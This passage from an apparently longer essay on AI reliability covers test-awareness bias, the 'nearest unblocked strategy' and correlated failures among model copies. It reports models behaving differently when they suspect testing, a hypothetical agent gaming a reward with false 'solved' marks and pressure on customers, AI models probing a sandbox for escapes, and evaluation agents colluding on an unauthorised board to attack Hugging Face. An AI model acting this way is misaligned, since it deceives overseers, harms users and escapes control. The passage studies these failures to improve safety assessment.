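Let r be the failure rate when the model thinks it is in a test and u the rate when it does not. If it recognises a share s of the tests, the measured rate is

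s · r + (1 − s) · u

The same formula gives the failure rate in real use when applied to the share of real conversations that the model mistakes for tests. Suppose a model has GPT-5.2's recognition rates and fails once per million conversations when it suspects a test and 100 times per million when it does not. It will fail about twice per million conversations in tests and about 95 times per million in real use.

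More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. A cautious assessor could ignore every test that the model might have recognised as a test, which would leave only 11,000 of a million clean tests. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then rise from three per million to about 270 per million. That bound is valid only if the remaining tests resemble real use.

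Such a large correction may be unnecessary. GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into tests and real ones, and a model that can do this when asked may not do so unprompted, or may behave the same either way. However, a 2025 study of anti-scheming training by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, which is some evidence that awareness matters. The bias could also go the other way, because a model that believes nothing in a test is real may do things it would avoid in deployment, making its measured failure rate too high.

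Patching can make the bias worse. A developer who keeps whichever patch gives the best test results will favour patches that make the model safer and also patches that make it better at detecting tests. Test results can't distinguish the two, so the developer needs a separate check for test detection, like the one in Chen and colleagues' search for patches.

The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use, as OpenAI's simulated conversations did. Nearly all of those would count under the cautious rule. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents that use tools, because the tester has to imitate a whole computer system convincingly. Monitoring after release avoids this problem but finds failures only after they have reached users. For the most severe failures, an assessor can instead assume the worst about the model and ask what it could damage if it behaved badly whenever nobody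 was testing it. That depends on the permissions the developer gives the model, which are much easier to check than its behaviour in situations it does not recognise as tests.

### When a patch blocks one path and leaves another open

Adding up failure rates, as in "How much removing a fault lowers the failure rate", assumes that the failures a repair prevents are not replaced by others. That holds for a worn bearing, but a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal might get around the repair by finding another way that also causes a failure.

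Suppose that a company rewards a customer-service agent for closing complaints quickly. The agent has four ways of closing one:

| What the agent does | Share of complaints before the patch | After blocking false "solved" marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks an unsolved complaint as solved | 60% | 0 |
| Sends it to another department without need | 25% | 62.5% |
| Presses the customer to withdraw it | 10% | 25% |
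| Solves the problem | 5% | 12.5% |

Before the patch, the agent mistreats 95% of customers. The company then blocks the most common kind of failure, which affects 60% of customers. If the agent spreads the blocked cases over the remaining options in proportion to how often it used them before, the rate drops only to 87.5%, rather than the 35% the company might expect. An agent that always chose the highest-scoring option could do even worse, mistreating every customer until the company had blocked the last form of cheating.

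Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, named this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a powerful optimiser pursues a goal that its designers do not share, and they forbid the method it would otherwise use, it will search for the most similar method still allowed. That method is likely to be harmful for the same reasons as the first. The designers would also have trouble listing all such methods in advance, especially if the system is better than they are at finding them.

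The Go experiments fit this description, except that the attacker did the searching. When a defence blocked one line of play, a newly trained opponent usually found a similar one. The argument is weaker when applied to the patched system itself, because it assumes that a patch doesn't change the system's aims. Fine-tuning can change a model's general tendencies, as some of Chen and colleagues' patches seem to have done. The argument applies more strongly to a rule that blocks one action but leaves the reward unchanged.

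The highest-scoring option left after a patch may be harmless. If solving complaints had scored almost as well as cheating, the first patch might have been enough. The company could therefore reward the agent for problems that customers confirm as solved, which would change the ranking of all four options at once.

Blocking a whole class of paths can also help. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering shared templates that privileged code relied on. Mozilla stopped fixing these cases one at a time and made the templates unchangeable by default. When it later used AI models to look for escapes, its logs showed many attempts to alter the templates, all of which failed. The models did find other ways out of the sandbox, as one would expect from the argument, but Mozilla could then fix each one.

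Developers measuring the failure rate after a patch should therefore count every harmful route to the same goal. In the complaints example, false "solved" marks would fall to zero while the number of customers with unsolved problems barely changed, so the developer would need to count those customers to see how little the patch had achieved. If there are too many possible routes to list, the developer can restrict the outcome, for instance by not letting the agent close any complaint until the customer agrees.

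### Copies that fail together

Hardware engineers often make a system safer by adding spare parts. If two pumps each fail on one demand in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. A flood or a design error can disable both pumps, so engineers allow for such common-mode failures separately, as Littlewood and Rushby did for reactor protection. Copies of a learned model always have a common cause of failure, because they have the same weights and therefore the same faults.

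Random outputs make the copies differ a little. If q(x) is the chance that the model fails on input x, the chance that two separate copies both fail on the next input is

Σ P(x) · q(x)²

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on one input in 100 and never on the rest. Its probability of failure on demand is one in 1,000. If two copies receive each input and fail independently of each other on that input, the probability that both fail is one in 10,000. This is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the overall probability by itself. If the model instead always fails on one input in 1,000 and never on the rest, the second copy adds no protection.

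Two different models would fail together less often if they tended to fail on different inputs. For example, if one model fails only on questions about doses and another only on questions about dates, they never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues mention a theoretical result for conventional software that programs deliberately made to differ can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. Real models may fail on the same inputs, as two monitors can, so a developer has to measure how often this happens.

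Copies are more dangerous when they can communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August. The roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

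If each agent had joined independently with a 1% chance, about 12 would have joined on average, and the chance of 50 or more joining would have been far below one in a trillion. The average risk per agent therefore doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. The table compares two imaginary sets of evaluations, each with 1,200 agents and the same average risk. In the first, agents join attacks independently. In the second, one evaluation in 1,000 has conditions that lead 700 agents to join, and the rest have no attackers.

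| | Independent agents | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attackers per evaluation | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance of at least one attacker | 50% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 4 in a billion | 0.1% |

When agents' failures share a cause, most evaluations find no problems, but the rare failures are disastrous. Agents that fail independently do so often, but usually only one or two at a time, which gives developers many small failures to learn from. The system with the shared cause therefore looks safer, even though its worst failures are larger.

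The shared weights may not explain the whole incident. When agents exchange messages, one agent's discovery can spread to the rest, and each agent that joins in may encourage others to do the same. Littlewood and colleagues raised a similar question about human attackers who learn from one another. Whether the cause was shared weights, messages or both, an assessor should count the evaluation as close to a single trial. Treating the 1,200 agents as separate tests would repeat the mistake about dependent results described in "What a record without failures can show".

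Adding different layers of protection doesn't entirely restore independence, because an attacker can work on one layer at a time. Suppose a model and a filter each let one harmful request in 1,000 through by chance. If their mistakes are independent, ordinary users will get past both about once in a million such requests. But an attacker who needs 100 hours to get past either one may need only about 200 hours to get past both. A second layer is still worth having, but it may only add to an attacker's effort, so an assessor who multiplied the probabilities would greatly exaggerate its value against attacks.

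When failures are not independent, limiting the worst case is safer than relying on a product of small probabilities. An assessor can assume that every copy of a model fails at once and estimate the harm. Suppose a bank uses 1,200 agents to make payments. If each agent can pay out up to $1,000 a day, the bank could lose $1.2 million a day. A shared limit of $50,000 a day would cap the loss at that amount, whatever the cause of the failure and however many agents are involved.

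Releasing a new version gradually works in a similar way. If a new fault would cause 10,000 failures a day across the whole service, and the developer needs a day to notice it, giving the new version to 1% of users first limits the failures to about 100. This helps only if the fault causes failures during the trial. A fault like the one on 29 February in the leap-year program could cause none until everyone had the new version.

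Such limits have to work even when the model tries to bypass them, so they should not depend on the model's cooperation or on another copy of it. Simple conventional software can enforce a payment limit or a maximum drug dose. Limiting an agent's actions is harder when its job requires internet access. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, so developers have to count evaluations as exposure too.
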